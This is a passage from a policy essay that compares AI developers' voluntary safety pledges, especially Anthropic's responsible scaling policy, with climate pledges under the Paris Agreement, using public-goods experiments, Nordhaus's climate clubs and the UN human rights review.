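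Pausing alone might still achieve something if it changed other people's minds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. But they argue that a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have spurred the joint action the company says it needs. Karnofsky is doubtful because of what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced the 2025 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a pause in these conditions would look like crying wolf. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but does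 not want to promise it in advance.

The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, since its conclusion is that the company should keep building. One reader commented on Karnofsky's post that it was astonishing people could discuss the change at such length without mentioning the money. The reader wrote that Dario Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and that Karnofsky was too, through his marriage.

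A financial motive does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether Anthropic acts on the argument even when that is inconvenient. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that it fell short in two ways. If only joint action can work, the company should push harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing. It could also have made more promises that are easy to keep whatever rivals do, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

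Another weakness is that any developer can use the same reasoning, since each can see itself as the responsible one. In the Magdeburg experiment, players graded themselves and one another at the end. They gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received 3.6 from the rest of the group, where lower grades are better. If each of the five developers believes it is more careful than the others, none of them pauses.

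The argument may even help cause the race it describes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approves of the company's candour but warns that endorsing "race logic" will make others less willing to make sacrifices. The experiment gives this some support. Players contributed about three-quarters of a chip more for each extra chip they expected the others to contribute on average. This doesn't prove that expectations cause restraint, since generous people may simply expect others to give more. But a safety-minded company that calls lone restraint futile is unlikely to raise expectations of restraint.

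### How AI differs from climate change

Much of the evidence on pledges comes from climate policy, where the cooperation problem differs from AI's in several ways. AI's clearest advantage is its small number of actors. The Paris Agreement has about 195 members, whereas Williams and Freund count twelve companies with safety frameworks. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that free-riding generally becomes more tempting as a group grows, and a dozen companies can watch one another more easily than 195 governments can. But small numbers help less if a single party can undo everyone else's work. A country that breaks its climate pledge adds to warming roughly in proportion to its extra emissions, while one AI developer could cause a catastrophe with a single badly protected model.

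AI companies also keep more of the benefit of some safety measures than a country keeps when it cuts emissions, which helps the whole world. For example, a company that protects its model weights from terrorists also protects its most valuable property from commercial thieves. In the five-developer example, if a unit of safety saved its buyer a further 0.7 in this way, a developer would gain 0.1 by buying it even if no one else did, and no pledge would be necessary. This may be one reason why security appears in nearly all the company frameworks. Companies don't have this extra incentive to adopt measures that mainly protect other people, or to pause for a long time.

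The value of being first probably weakens AI pledges more than anything else. A country that cuts emissions may lose some factories to countries that don't, and its lower demand for fuel makes fuel cheaper elsewhere, but it can remain rich. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors within months, and if its rivals' models then begin to speed up AI research, it may never catch up. Developers therefore lose more by holding back as models become more powerful, which is also when restraint matters most. A developer with a long lead can more easily wait, and Anthropic still promises that if it has such a lead, it will delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

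Secrecy makes this worse. Governments can estimate each other's emissions from figures on fuel use, but AI companies reveal little about their training runs, unreleased models or security. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals have strong safeguards, even though some of its own promises depend on whether they do. Review had little effect on what the players in Magdeburg gave, even though they could see every contribution.

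Governments write new climate plans every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revisions let a company correct mistakes quickly and give critics more chances to object. But Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Even a sound review may therefore cover a model that the company has already replaced.

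Finally, AI safety has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide, which climate negotiators can count even if governments have stated their pledges in different terms. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would show when a model became dangerous, and that this would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But when some models came close to a threshold, the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could conclude from the same results that its model was still below the threshold, and the more expensive the required safeguards, the stronger its incentive to do so. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that such a company had broken its pledge.

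## The case for pledges that depend on what others do

A third view is that voluntary pledges stall because each is fixed regardless of what others do. A government that promises to cut emissions by 20 per cent is committed to that figure whether its neighbours cut theirs by 30 per cent or not at all. Its neighbours' pledges are fixed too, so promising more does not get them to cut more. The proposed remedy is a conditional commitment, a pledge whose content depends on what others pledge or do.

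*Price carbon* (2015), which MacKay wrote with three economists shortly before the Paris climate conference, summed up the idea of conditional pledges as "I will if you will". MacKay and his co-authors predicted that repeated review would lower ambition, not raise it as the Paris negotiators hoped. In *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), supporters of conditional pledges base this prediction partly on laboratory games in which players repeatedly pay into a common pot and see what everyone gave after each round. By far the most common result is that players give something in the first round and less in later ones, because they dislike being taken advantage of. A player who commits alone can encourage the others, but the effect is usually small.

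### Holding everyone to the lowest pledge

In MacKay's example, ten selfish players with $10 each pledge money to a pot. A referee collects the money, doubles the total and shares it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it. If players pay exactly what they pledged, the selfish choice is to pledge nothing. The referee then changes the rule so that everyone pays the lowest amount pledged. Players who pledge $10 now end up with at least the $10 they started with and perhaps $20, so all ten pledge everything and leave with $20.

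Suppose the five AI developers adopt this rule, and a unit of safety still costs its buyer 1 and is worth 0.4 to each developer. The developer with the lowest pledge can now raise everyone's purchases by raising its pledge. Another unit costs it 1 but returns 2, because all five developers buy one, so it gains 1. Any other developer loses nothing by pledging more. All five therefore pledge the maximum of 10 units, and each gains 10 instead of 0.

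The rule still needs someone to enforce it. MacKay argues that enforcement and a common commitment depend on each other, and compares them to a speed limit. If drivers chose their own limits, the police would have nothing useful to enforce. Drivers accept a common limit that is lower than almost any of them would choose alone, because it also slows everyone else.

A common commitment also needs terms that everyone can accept. Before Kyoto, negotiators considered at least ten formulas for dividing up emission cuts and could not agree on any. In the book by Cramton and colleagues, the economist Weitzman proposes a single minimum price on carbon emissions. Each country could impose it through a tax or a permit system and would keep the revenue. A government negotiating its own emissions cap wants it to be as loose as possible, but a government negotiating a common price has reasons to want it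 both low and high, because a higher price costs it more at home but makes every other country cut more. Weitzman argues that for an average country, these effects balance at about the price that is best for the world. He admits that he can't prove that governments would find one price easier to negotiate than many caps.

Countries would still disagree about the price. Nordhaus (2015) modelled fifteen countries and regions in *Climate Clubs* and estimated the common price each would prefer if a tonne of carbon dioxide did $25 of damage worldwide. The estimates included $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. If the lowest pledge bound everyone, the price would be $9, which is three times what the regions would charge on average without an agreement but far below $25.

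AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a carbon price. Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained certain risks, but accepts that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. Security may be easier to put on a common scale. Anthropic's recommendations already refer to numbered security levels from RAND, a research organisation, so in principle each developer could name a level and all could be held to the lowest level named.

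### The Munich experiment

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the lowest-pledge rule on 500 people in Munich. Ockenfels was one of MacKay's co-authors and so had a stake in the result, but he and Schmidt registered the experiment in advance.

Participants played five rounds in groups of four, which were randomly redrawn each round. Each player could keep their money or invest some of it in a group project. In the main version, players had different amounts of money, and each unit invested returned 0.4 to 0.8 units to each player, depending on the player's type. Keeping the money was therefore always the selfish choice, but the group did best if its members invested 300 units in total.

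In each round, players first decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals before committing themselves. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation:

- **Individual:** each player committed only to their own investment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- **Tailored:** the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them, as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do.
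- **Uniform:** each player proposed a minimum for everyone in the negotiation, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them.

In one version of the game the computer enforced the commitments, and in another players could break them freely. A third version also enforced the commitments but gave all four players the same money and the same returns. The table shows how many players joined, and gives average commitments and investments across all players as a percentage of the best level for the group.

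| Version | Measure | Individual | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different players, enforced** | Joined | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| | Committed | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| | Invested | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Different players, not enforced** | Joined | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| | Committed | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| | Invested | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Identical players, enforced** | Joined | 83% | 74% | 63% |
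| | Committed | 37% | 42% | 49% |
| | Invested | 41% | 58% | 57% |

With different players and enforcement, the uniform rule nearly doubled investment. Only 43 per cent of tailored negotiations produced a deal, though players who reached one committed to 87 per cent of the best level. Under the uniform rule, groups in which all four players joined committed to 96 per cent of that level.

Enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under the uniform rule but only 11 under individual commitments, which supports MacKay's point about speed limits. Even when nobody enforced the uniform rule, players invested 52 per cent of the best level, more than they did under either of the other arrangements with enforcement. Under individual commitments without enforcement, players pledged 65 per cent but invested only about half of what they pledged.

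When the players were identical, the uniform rule drew in only 63 per cent of them. Tailored negotiations did as well in that case, because an equal split was the obvious deal. The main advantage of the uniform rule over tailored deals therefore seems to be that it spares very different parties an argument about who should do how much. The experimenters also imposed the rule, whereas governments or companies would first have to agree to it. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries some will always want to do very little, and that a rule based on the lowest pledge would then block any cooperation. They suggest starting with a few large economies.

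### Why the stable group is small

The lowest-pledge rule binds only those who join. A developer that stays out pays nothing and still gains 0.4 from every unit the members buy. The table shows the results if every member buys 10 units.

| Developers inside | Each member's net result | Each outsider's net result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +10 | – |
| 4 | +6 | +16 |
| 3 | +2 | +12 |
| 2 | −2 | +8 |

If all five developers are in the group, one that leaves improves its result from 10 to 16. With four in the group, a leaver goes from 6 to 12. With three, a leaver would drop from 2 to 0, because the remaining two would each lose 2 by buying 10 units and so would buy nothing. Neither outsider would join the group of three, because joining would lower its result from 12 to 6. The stable group is therefore three, and it buys 30 of the possible 50 units. Outsiders do six times as well as members, so every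 developer would prefer to wait for three others to form the group.

By the same calculation, groups of four identical players in Munich should have settled on two members each. Instead, 63 per cent of players joined, which is somewhat more cooperative than pure self-interest would predict, but more than a third still stayed out.

A stricter condition could in theory keep all five developers in the agreement. If each promised to buy 10 units only if the other four did the same, a developer that left would get 0 instead of 16. But the threat to stop buying is hard to believe, because the remaining four could still get 6 each if they continued and would get nothing if they stopped. Nordhaus makes the same objection to climate treaties that would dissolve if one country broke them, since the punishment also hurts the countries that impose it.

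### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes a climate club, whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the five-developer example, a penalty of more than 6 on each outsider would lead all five to join. The threat of a tariff is also more believable than the threat to dissolve a treaty, because in Nordhaus's model a small tariff benefits the countries that charge it.

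Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. For example, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff if the carbon price were $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries were already members. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off in the club than outside it.

With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all the possible gains. At $100, a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. Cutting emissions had become so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which did them little harm because few members were charging it. At mid-range tariff rates, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50. A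 club can therefore demand more than a purely voluntary agreement, but only as long as the penalty for staying out exceeds the cost of joining.

These results assume that governments change trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders don't retaliate. The low tariffs also depend on the model. Using a later model, Bourany (2024) found that the best club would have a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50 per cent tariff, and would still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran.

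A club of AI developers could not charge tariffs, so governments or large customers would have to penalise outsiders. Even then, one careless outsider could cause a disaster alone. Nordhaus's model leaves out catastrophic thresholds of this kind, which he says would raise different problems.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals do more

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The most demanding one applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection for its own highly capable models, and will delay development and deployment until it does.

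This has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing pledge among the five developers, because a single careless competitor cancels the obligation, however careful the others are. A promise to adopt strong protections once, say, two leading rivals had them would be harder to cancel, and it would be enough to sustain the group of three in the five-developer example.

Another promise applies if even one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for no more than roughly what it cost the competitor. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match or exceed that safeguard, but it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this clause as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to copy it.

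The remaining promise is to delay a risky model while Anthropic has a clear lead. If a rival catches up, the promise no longer binds Anthropic, even if the rival's protections are poor.

The promises about a lead and careful competitors will have no effect until a model counts as highly capable. A model qualifies only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

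### What it may do if they do less

Other clauses have let Anthropic weaken its safeguards to match its rivals, and Williams and Freund trace how these clauses expanded. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

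Before the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might lead to much the same safeguards. But Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell what its rivals are doing, and in those cases the weaker requirement now applies instead of the stronger one.

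The current policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis.

Anthropic places some limits on the argument. It promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. If it relies on marginal risk when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

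In all these clauses, Anthropic decides whether the condition is met. MacKay's game has a referee who reads every pledge, but here Anthropic, one of the players, judges its rivals' safeguards, its own lead and the cost of catching up. It has a commercial reason to find that the conditions for stronger safeguards have not arrived and that its marginal risk is small. It also defines "highly capable", and it revised that definition in April and July 2026, saying that the threshold had proved difficult to define precisely. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes, so it is unlikely to test whether the company judged its competitors correctly.

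## Do pledges get stronger from round to round? The Paris climate agreement

Governments have made three rounds of climate pledges under the Paris Agreement, in 2015, 2020–21 and 2025. Pledges and policies both improved a great deal between the first and second rounds, but projected warming has hardly changed since 2021. People still dispute how much of the early improvement the Agreement caused.

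### From Japan's proposal to Paris

In 1991, during talks on the UN climate convention, Japan proposed that countries pledge their own measures and let others review them. Environmental campaigners mocked the idea as "hedge and retreat", and negotiators set it aside. Six years later, in Kyoto, they agreed on binding targets for rich countries instead.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to negotiate what would follow Kyoto, but could not agree on a treaty. In the final hours, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, drafted a short accord under which each country would list its own target or measures for 2020. The conference "took note" of the accord without adopting it, but all the largest emitters submitted pledges.

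According to the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the 2026 climate conference, rich countries as a group did not cut emissions by the 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels that the UN's climate science panel had indicated for 2020. The Paris Agreement put Copenhagen's approach into a treaty in 2015 and added a timetable for new pledges.

### How a round works

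A round starts with the global stocktake of collective progress. Just over a year later, each country must submit a new NDC. The deadline falls nine to twelve months before that year's climate conference, so that the UN climate secretariat can add up the plans before ministers meet.

The ratchet in Article 4.3 is only an expectation. The negotiators wrote that each new NDC "will" go further than the last, rather than "shall", the word they used for legal duties. They also gave nobody the job of deciding whether a new plan does go further. Brazil's update of December 2020 shows how little the ratchet constrains a government. It kept the old percentage cuts from 2005 levels but applied them to a higher estimate of 2005 emissions, which allowed Brazil to emit more than under its previous plan.

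The first progress reports under Article 13 were due at the end of 2024. By November 2026, the COP31 Presidency had counted 140 reports and 112 expert reviews, so more than a quarter of the parties were almost two years late. Article 15's non-punitive compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a country files no plan or no report, but not because a plan is weak.

At the end of the first stocktake, in Dubai in December 2023, governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels and asked one another to revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets. Only 13 countries updated those targets in the next round, according to *UNEP*, an article by Tandon and Keating (2025) for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

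### Who files, and when

| Round | Filed by the first deadline or cut-off | Filed later |
|---|---|---|
| **2015** | 147 countries by 1 October | 187 by mid-December 2015 |
| **2020–21** | 75 by the end of 2020 | More than 140 by November 2021 |
| **2025** | About 5 per cent by February 2025 | 113 by 9 November 2025; 167 by 18 November 2026 |

Most governments still take part, but they have become slower to submit pledges. The pandemic delayed the second round, but nothing comparable explains the delay in the third, when 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Tandon and Keating. The 113 parties that had filed new plans by the following November produced about 69 per cent of the world's 2019 emissions, according to Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). Ministers therefore began that month's conference in Belém,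 Brazil, without new plans for nearly a third of emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes the round as late, insufficient and incomplete.

The COP31 Presidency's count of 167 is about 86 per cent of the remaining parties, so late filing has not led to widespread refusal to file. But a country that files a year and a half late misses the conference at which other countries were supposed to compare its plan with their own.

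### How much more countries promise

The first pledges were far too weak for the Agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. In *Emissions Gap*, Murray cites an early UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate that the pledges would deliver only a third of the necessary emissions cuts.

Several large economies raised their targets sharply in the second round. The European Union's target for 2030 went from 40 to 55 per cent below 1990 levels, and Japan's from 26 to 46 per cent below 2013 levels. But other countries resubmitted their old targets or, like Brazil, filed weaker ones. UNEP calculated in 2021 that the new pledges together would cut projected 2030 emissions by only 7.5 per cent, while a path to 2°C required a cut of about 30 per cent.

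Pledges had become more precise by then. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*, a later review of 168 plans covering 195 parties, found that 94 per cent of parties had given a numerical target. Yet even if every party met those targets, emissions in 2030 would be about the same as in 2019.

In the third round, China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Its main earlier targets were for emissions per unit of economic output, so total emissions could still grow with the economy.

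The pledges were expected to cut emissions only slightly, and the estimated cut soon shrank. In his *Message to parties and observers* of November 2025, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, estimated that they would bring emissions in 2035 to around 12 per cent below 2019 levels. A year later the UN's estimate was 6 per cent, about a tenth of what 1.5°C requires, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The newspaper connects the fall with the American withdrawal from the Agreement. The withdrawal may not fully explain it, because UNEP had expected the withdrawal to reduce the cut by only 3 or 4 percentage points, from 12–15 per cent to 9–11 per cent, as AEA reported.

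UNEP's 2026 figures measure cuts from 2025 instead of 2019, which makes them look larger because emissions rose in between. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary, gives a cut of 11 to 15 per cent by 2035 from the new plans. If emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, the average since 2016, that is about 7 to 11 per cent below 2019 levels.

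### What the pledges mean for warming

Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate plans, has published estimates of warming by 2100 since before the Paris conference. The table compares its estimates after each round.

| Assumption | Late 2015 | November 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current policies continue** | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | 2.7°C |
| **Governments meet their targets for 2030, and for 2035 in the latest estimate** | 2.7°C | 2.4°C | 2.6°C |
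| **Governments also meet every announced net-zero target** | – | 1.8°C | 1.9°C |

The current-policy estimate fell by 0.9°C in the first six years and was unchanged over the next five. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", as advances in some countries cancelled out retreats in others. The group has changed its methods since 2015, so differences of a tenth of a degree mean little, but a change of 0.9°C is too large to dismiss.

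Policies now in force lead to roughly the warming that the first pledges implied in 2015, but they fall short of governments' later pledges. The G20, a group of the largest economies, was not on track even for its 2030 pledges, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch government research agency PBL.

The targets for 2030 and 2035 now lower projected warming by only a tenth of a degree compared with current policies. This is partly because some countries' targets are weaker than what they are already on course to achieve, in which case Climate Action Tracker uses their projected emissions instead. These governments can keep their pledges without doing anything new, which is the pattern Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about.

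UNEP's estimates differ slightly. It projects 2.6°C of warming if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Its projection for pledges was 0.1°C lower a year earlier.

### When the method moves the number

In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP lowered its estimate of warming under the pledges to 2.3–2.5°C, from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. It attributed 0.1°C of the fall to changes in its methods and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. That left a reduction of about 0.1°C from governments' new pledges and actions.

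Climate Action Tracker also accounted for the withdrawal a year before UNEP. It removed the American targets in 2025, which added 0.06–0.07°C to its warming estimate. UNEP used the group's data in its 2026 report, so the two estimates of the withdrawal's effect are not independent, and the 2026 increase partly reflects a change that the group had already counted.

In 2026 UNEP also changed the scenario it measures pledges against. In the old scenario, which is no longer possible, deep cuts began in 2020 and warming barely exceeded 1.5°C. In the new one, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to the summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, the 2035 pledges would have fallen short of the old scenario by 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, but they fall short of the new one by 16 billion. The change of scenario therefore reduced the gap by 9 billion tonnes without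 any new pledges.

Emissions are a steadier guide. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that average growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### Two American withdrawals

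Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. The United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later and set a much stronger target. In December 2024 Biden's government filed a plan for 2035, which made the United States one of the few countries to meet the February 2025 deadline. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

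Other governments did not cut back their efforts in response to the first American withdrawal, which suggests that those efforts did not depend on America's. No other country left the agreement. China announced in September 2020 that it would aim for carbon neutrality by 2060, and the European Union adopted its stronger 2030 target that December, although by then Biden had won the election and promised to return.

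The second case is less clear. Jennifer Morgan, a former climate envoy, argued in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that other countries remained committed despite both withdrawals. The 167 new plans support her view on participation, but most were modest, and Climate Action Tracker names Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries rolling back their policies. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that American diplomats were trying to make other countries pull back too. The plans were probably late for other reasons, since the deadline passed only three weeks after Trump's order.

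American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, as power demand grew and coal use recovered. The American government asked UNEP to remove US data from the 2025 report, according to Inside Climate News. UNEP could still publish the increase a year later because researchers could estimate it without the government's help.

### The Antalya conference

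The 2026 climate conference, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall decision. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the EU, which it says threatened to walk out. They wrote it for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to many developing countries' positions. The conference presidency pointed out that countries had still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

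A less prominent dispute, over whether to add guidance on what an NDC should contain, matters more for future rounds. Governments had already postponed the subject in 2024. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that the EU, the UK and other rich countries, together with small island states and the least developed countries, wanted future pledges that people could measure and compare. India, the African and Arab groups and a bloc that includes China replied that the Agreement leaves the content to each country. Egypt objected that nobody had defined what a plan in line with 1.5°C would be.

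The opponents have a point, because a common format could be used to impose common targets. But without a common format, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a new pledge is stronger than the last. The conference decides by consensus, so any bloc can prevent the change. It reached no agreement, so the item passes automatically to the next session.

Lack of money is a similar obstacle. Many developing countries make part of their NDC conditional on outside support, which is a form of conditional commitment. UNEP estimated in 2025 that carrying out those conditional parts would lower projected warming from 2.5°C to 2.3°C. According to the draft decision, developing countries' plans report costs of $455–584 billion a year until 2030. Many of these countries left Antalya complaining about the lack of progress on finance.

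Some countries are moving ahead in smaller groups. About 80 of them signed a target in Antalya of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035. The EU also charges for the carbon in some imports, which is the closest existing measure to Nordhaus's club tariff. Chatterjee and Kung list this charge among developing countries' grievances.

### Did the Agreement cause the improvement?

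UN bodies tend to credit the Agreement for the fall in projected warming. UNEP claimed in 2025 that it had played a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The usual evidence is a comparison of projections over time. Dawn, for example, reports that the world was heading for around 4°C of warming when governments signed the Agreement and is now heading for 2.6°C if they keep their pledges.

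That comparison overstates the Agreement's effect. Warming of 2.6°C is projected if governments do everything they have promised, and 4°C if there is little or no climate policy. Stiell likewise compared the 2035 pledges with an earlier expectation that emissions would rise by 20 to 48 per cent, but explained in a footnote that this range came from three scenarios with no climate policies or very moderate ones. Governments already had some policies in 2015, so it is fairer to compare projected warming under those policies with projected warming under the policies in place now, which is 0.9°C lower. The Agreement accounts for at most that much of the improvement, since other things were changing too.

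The main rival explanation is cheaper technology. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025.

Technology can't be the full answer, though. Clean power kept spreading after 2021, but the warming outlook did not improve. Methane emissions rose by 3.5 per cent between 2020 and 2023, even though oil and gas companies could stop many of their leaks cheaply. Solar power became cheap partly because governments had subsidised it for years, mostly before Paris. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but that doesn't show whether governments adopted those policies because of the Agreement.

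Domestic politics explains some of the sharpest changes in countries' climate action, which happened while the Agreement's rules stayed the same. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 31 per cent in 2024, under a president who had campaigned on protecting the forest. American climate policy reversed with each change of president.

The best evidence for the Agreement may be the spread of net-zero targets, which are promises to emit no more greenhouse gas than a country removes. Few countries had one before 2015. The Agreement set a collective goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and most new NDCs now refer to a national long-term target. According to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), the total emissions that countries have pledged for 2035 fall roughly on a straight line from their expected 2030 emissions to net zero. This suggests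 that many governments chose their 2035 figure by working backwards from a long-term target.

If so, the shared goal shaped the pledges more than the reviews did, as most reviews took place only after governments had written their plans. But net-zero promises are the easiest to make, because most fall due around 2050, when today's ministers will have left office. Climate Action Tracker estimates that binding long-term targets lower expected warming from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, and that current policies lead to 2.7°C.

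### When climate pledges tighten

Pledges under the Paris Agreement have tightened when the next step had become affordable and the government in power already wanted to take it. The five-year round gave such governments a deadline and an audience for their pledges. It has led reluctant governments to do little more than file a plan, and in 2025 most of them missed the deadline for that. Falling costs alone were not enough either, or pledges would have tightened more since 2021.

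Researchers could separate the possible causes more cleanly than the annual projections do by taking a single model, keeping its methods fixed and replacing the 2015 inputs one at a time, first the technology costs, then the policies and then the pledges. This would show how much of the 0.9°C each accounts for, but not why governments changed their policies. To find that out, historians would need cabinet papers from several large emitters. The Agreement deserves some credit if ministers raised a target because a deadline or a review was approaching, but little if officials copied the figure from an existing energy plan.

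The next round, due in 2030, will allow a direct test of whether review works. By then some countries will have gone through two or three expert reviews and others none. Researchers could compare countries with similar wealth and energy supplies to see whether the reviewed ones raised their targets more and came closer to meeting them. Countries that report on time, and so get reviewed, are probably more committed to begin with, which would make review look more effective than it is. If even these countries do no better than the rest, that would be strong evidence against review's effectiveness.

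## Does criticism from other governments change conduct? The UN human rights review

Most countries wrote their pledges under the Paris Agreement before anyone had reviewed them, so climate policy offers little evidence on whether review works. The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is a better test, because governments have used it to question one another about human rights since 2008. They accept most of the recommendations they receive and take some action on many of them within a few years. But the main studies cannot show how much of this action governments would have taken anyway.

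### One recommendation to Canada

Canada had its first review in February 2009. In Geneva, a Canadian delegation presented its government's report, one of the three background documents, and other governments replied with questions and recommendations. The 47 members of the Human Rights Council conduct the reviews, but any UN member may speak. Terman and Voeten (2017) report in *The relational politics of shame* that the reviewed state has 70 minutes to speak and the other states share 140, which gives them about three minutes each.

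Denmark recommended that Canada reconsider its stance on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Canada had voted against in 2007, along with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. After the session, the reviewed state answers each recommendation, and the full Council later adopts a report that records the answers. Canada cited "concerns with respect to the wording" and did not accept Denmark's recommendation, which it would now mark "noted".

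In November 2010 Canada endorsed the declaration after all. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) lists the endorsement among the review's success stories. It was a cautious endorsement, since the government called the declaration aspirational and stressed that it was not legally binding. Canada was reviewed again in 2013, 2018 and 2023. In 2016 a new government dropped the remaining objections, and in June 2021 parliament passed a law requiring the government to bring federal law into line with the declaration.

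Denmark eventually got more than it had asked for, but its request probably wasn't the reason. All four opponents endorsed the declaration between April 2009 and December 2010. Australia was the first, almost two years before its own first review, under a government elected in 2007. In Canada, too, the biggest change followed an election.

### Easy recommendations and hard ones

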